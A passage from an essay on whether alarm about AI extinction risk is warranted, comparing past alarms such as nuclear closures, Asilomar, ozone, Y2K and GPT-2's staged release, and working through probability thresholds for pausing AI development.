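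Closing the reactors could still have been worthwhile if it prevented a terrible accident. Suppose an accident costs €200 billion, a little more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. If the closures cost €8 billion a year, they would break even by preventing one such accident every 25 years. If they cost €3 billion a year, they would need to prevent one every 67 years. German reactors had never had an accident remotely like that. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of an accident to think the closures worth it.

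Alarm isn't solely to blame, though. In 2002 Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and it had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. The disaster revived a policy that already had many supporters.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japanese power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, and people heated their homes less. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that this caused at least 1,280 deaths in cold weather in Japan's 21 largest cities from 2011 to 2014. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if the rest of the country reacted in the same way. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

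Germany and Japan both fit the pattern Miles described, overreacting to the danger of radiation and underreacting to the more ordinary dangers of dirty air and cold homes. Japan was better able to change course. It had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024, whereas Germany closed its last three in 2023 and is dismantling its plants.

### Asilomar, the ozone layer and the year 2000

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned these rules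 into official guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within about three years, as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

The fear of recombinant DNA was apparently exaggerated, and it had costs. In 1978 a Harvard team had to work on the human insulin gene at a British military laboratory because the American rules were so strict. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for a moratorium, came to regret it. But American regulators approved insulin from modified bacteria in 1982, only eight years after the moratorium began. The scientists who asked for the pause also ran the experiments that later showed it was safe to loosen the rules, which made the restrictions much easier to undo.

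Alarm about the ozone layer also began in 1974, when two chemists calculated that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned the gases from most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The protocol first required them to halve production of the main gases, and later changes required a near-total phase-out. NASA scientists calculated in 2009 that without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. With the controls in place, the layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment.

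This was alarm at its most useful, but the ozone hole was an easier problem than AI because scientists could measure it and chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases. A safe substitute for the most capable AI models would also make restraint much cheaper, but nobody has one.

The year-2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and when the date came hardly anything went wrong. In one of the more serious failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

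The quiet New Year in 2000 could mean that the Y2K repairs worked or that there had been little to repair. Comparing countries that prepared more with those that prepared less can help tell which. Italy and Russia started late and spent relatively little, yet they had few serious problems, which suggests that much of the money spent elsewhere was wasted. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Both explanations are probably partly right. The comparison would be even harder for AI, because a model that escaped human control in one country would endanger all the others, so no country could serve as the unprepared one.

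| Alarm | How real the danger was | Cost of the response | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German reactors, 2011 | Real but small | €3–8 billion a year | Hardly |
| Japanese reactors, 2011 | Real; one accident had happened | At least 1,280 deaths in four years | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Apparently small | A seven-month pause and a few years of strict rules | Yes |
| Ozone layer, 1974 | Very large | Modest, because substitutes existed | No need |
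| Year-2000 bug | Disputed | $300 billion or more | No, but it was a one-time cost |

#### Choosing the cases

Alarm seems to kill if the only example is German reactors, and to save lives if the only example is ozone. Lewis lists forecasts that he thinks failed and leaves out those that came true. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, notes that Pinker cites the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which fear of a hypothetical disaster put people in danger. Both are fair examples of fear leading to aggression. They are less relevant to a fear that leads people to build less of something, though they do apply to the fear that China will win the AI race.

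A fairer method would be to collect alarms before knowing how they turned out. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner did something close to this for the European Environment Agency in 2013, reviewing 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They found only four that clearly were, including the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists still didn't know whether it was. The agency favors precaution, and a different reviewer might have counted more than four. But the cases came from the critics, so the review still shows how readily people call an alarm false before anyone has checked.

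No choice of cases can include one in which everybody died, so a long record of survival says little about how likely extinction is.

### The cost of crying wolf

A false alarm can do harm later by making people ignore a true one. The best evidence comes from tornadoes. Around three-quarters of American tornado warnings in the 1990s were false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared similar tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

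That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter found that longer notice prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused, so forecasters couldn't reduce casualties just by issuing more warnings or fewer. They would have to get better at telling which storms are dangerous.

It is also unclear how the effect works. In a 2015 study, Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed residents and found that people took shelter less often in counties with more false alarms, although their beliefs about the false-alarm rate didn't match the actual rate. Residents may have learned from their neighbors to ignore warnings, without keeping count of false alarms themselves.

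A well-known example from AI is GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for spam, fake news and impersonation. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other researchers had built similar models in the meantime.

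OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model lasted less than nine months and did little direct harm. Any lasting harm was to its credibility, because skeptics still bring up GPT-2 when a lab calls a new model too dangerous to release. It is unknown whether this has led anyone to ignore a good warning, though Coxon's 169 million views suggest that the public, at least, hadn't stopped listening. OpenAI had warned only that people might misuse the model, and had called the staged release an experiment, so its precaution turned out to be unnecessary but wasn't quite a false prediction.

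Warnings of extinction could damage credibility more if they come with dates. If 2031 arrives and everyone is alive, many people will say that *AI 2027* and Coxon were wrong. They may be judging Coxon by a prediction he didn't make, since he said what AI developers believe *could* happen by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is even harder to discredit fairly, because an event with a true chance of 10% doesn't happen nine times out of ten.

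Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists several ways in which calls for a pause could backfire. A pause could come too early and look pointless, which would make people less willing to pause when it would help. Or, if nobody heeds the calls and no catastrophe follows, the people who made them could lose their influence. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues instead that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot. He would presumably accept some loss of credibility, and whether that makes sense depends on how bad it is to act too early compared with too late.

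### How likely does the danger have to be?

Suppose a warning is right with probability p. If it is right and people ignore it, they lose L. If it is wrong and they hold back anyway, they lose R. In the simplest version, holding back fully prevents the loss when the warning is right, and neither choice costs anything when it turns out to be the correct one. Ignoring the warning then has an expected cost of p × L, and heeding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Restraint is better when

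p/(1 − p) > R/L

which is the same as p > R/(R + L).

If overreaction does one-twentieth as much harm as underreaction, restraint is better once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If overreaction means never having advanced AI, and that is as bad as extinction, p has to exceed 50%. Someone could therefore reasonably support a temporary pause and oppose a permanent one, with the same estimate of how dangerous AI is.

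Nobody knows in advance which kind of pause they will get. Suppose a temporary one costs a twentieth of L, a permanent one costs as much as L, and there is some chance that the first turns into the second:

| Chance that restraint becomes permanent | Expected R, as a share of L | Restraint is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 0.06 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 0.145 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.525 | 34% |
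| 100% | 1 | 50% |

At Hubinger's estimate of 10%, restraint is justified only if the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 6%. That threshold falls within the 1% to 10% range Mowshowitz gave for never building such AI, so a fairly small disagreement about politics could reverse the answer. With Alexander's lower estimate of 20%, the threshold rises to 21%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and at that level restraint is better unless it is certain to be permanent. Somebody who shares Messer's confidence that extinction isn't coming has no reason to accept even a pause with few downsides to prevent it.

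A reader who is unsure which of these people is right can't justify treating p as zero. If the doubters put the chance at 0.1% and are as likely to be right as Hubinger, the average of the two estimates is about 5%, just above the lowest threshold in the table.

Acting at such low probabilities also means that most alarms will look false afterward. Among dangers with a 5% chance of being real, about 19 out of 20 will turn out not to be, even when it was right to take precautions against all of them. If each false alarm makes people less willing to heed the next, as happens with tornado warnings, that loss counts toward R and raises the threshold somewhat.

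The chance that restraint fails also raises the value of p needed to justify a pause. If a pause prevents only half of the loss, p must be above about 9% instead of 5%, or above 67% if the pause is permanent. A ban that moved the work to a less careful country might prevent none of the loss.

#### Why Bostrom's threshold is 97%

Bostrom gets a much higher number than any of these by counting only the interests of people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and that a well-behaved superintelligence would cure aging and give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone instead, building it raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

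The formula for R and L gives the same answer. Each person loses 1,360 years of life if a safe superintelligence is never built (R) and 40 years if an unsafe one is built (L). R is then 34 times L, so the acceptable risk is 34/35, or 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk falls to 33%.

The answer depends heavily on whose lives count. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion, apparently his own, says that he wouldn't endorse this way of counting, all things considered. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considered the survival of humanity instead and found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. Even that seemed surprisingly high to Binder.

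The 97% also comes from a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Allowing for a delay gives a very different result, even if only living people count. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. A one-year delay that removed the whole danger would be worth those deaths if the risk exceeded 0.8%. If it removed only a tenth of the danger, the risk would have to exceed about 7%. Bostrom's more detailed models give similar results. The best choice in them, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often a pause of months or a few years once the systems exist and people can test them.

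#### Would a pause end?

Many people in this dispute could agree on a short pause if they believed it would be short. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that it would not be, because AI's fast progress depends mainly on investors putting in more and more money, and they would be hard to win back once they stopped. Progress after a pause would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips.

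A pause could cause AI funding to crash. Funding for AI research also collapsed in the 1970s and around 1990, but it came back both times once the technology became useful again. Investors would have a stronger reason to return now, since more than a billion people already use AI.

Prohibition is some evidence that even a deeply entrenched ban can be reversed. The American ban on alcohol was part of the Constitution, which is about as permanent as a democracy can make a law, and it lasted less than 14 years. But millions of people kept drinking, so they had a constant reason to want the law changed. Fewer people might miss superintelligence if it were banned, because they would never have had it. In that respect, the ban would be more like Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors, which few voters would notice except through their electricity bills.

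How a pause starts may affect how long it lasts. If only the leading lab slows down, the pause ends when a rival catches up, so Anthropic's six-week delay carries almost no risk of becoming permanent. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose, and an international ban more likely still, because the work could not continue in any country. He also thinks a moratorium is more likely to last if it results from a mass movement that stigmatizes superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

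Public alarm therefore has a drawback even for people who think p is high. It may be the only thing strong enough to get a pause, but it may also make the pause harder to end. A law that expired after two years unless legislators renewed it would reduce that problem, but companies that disliked the law could wait for it to expire.
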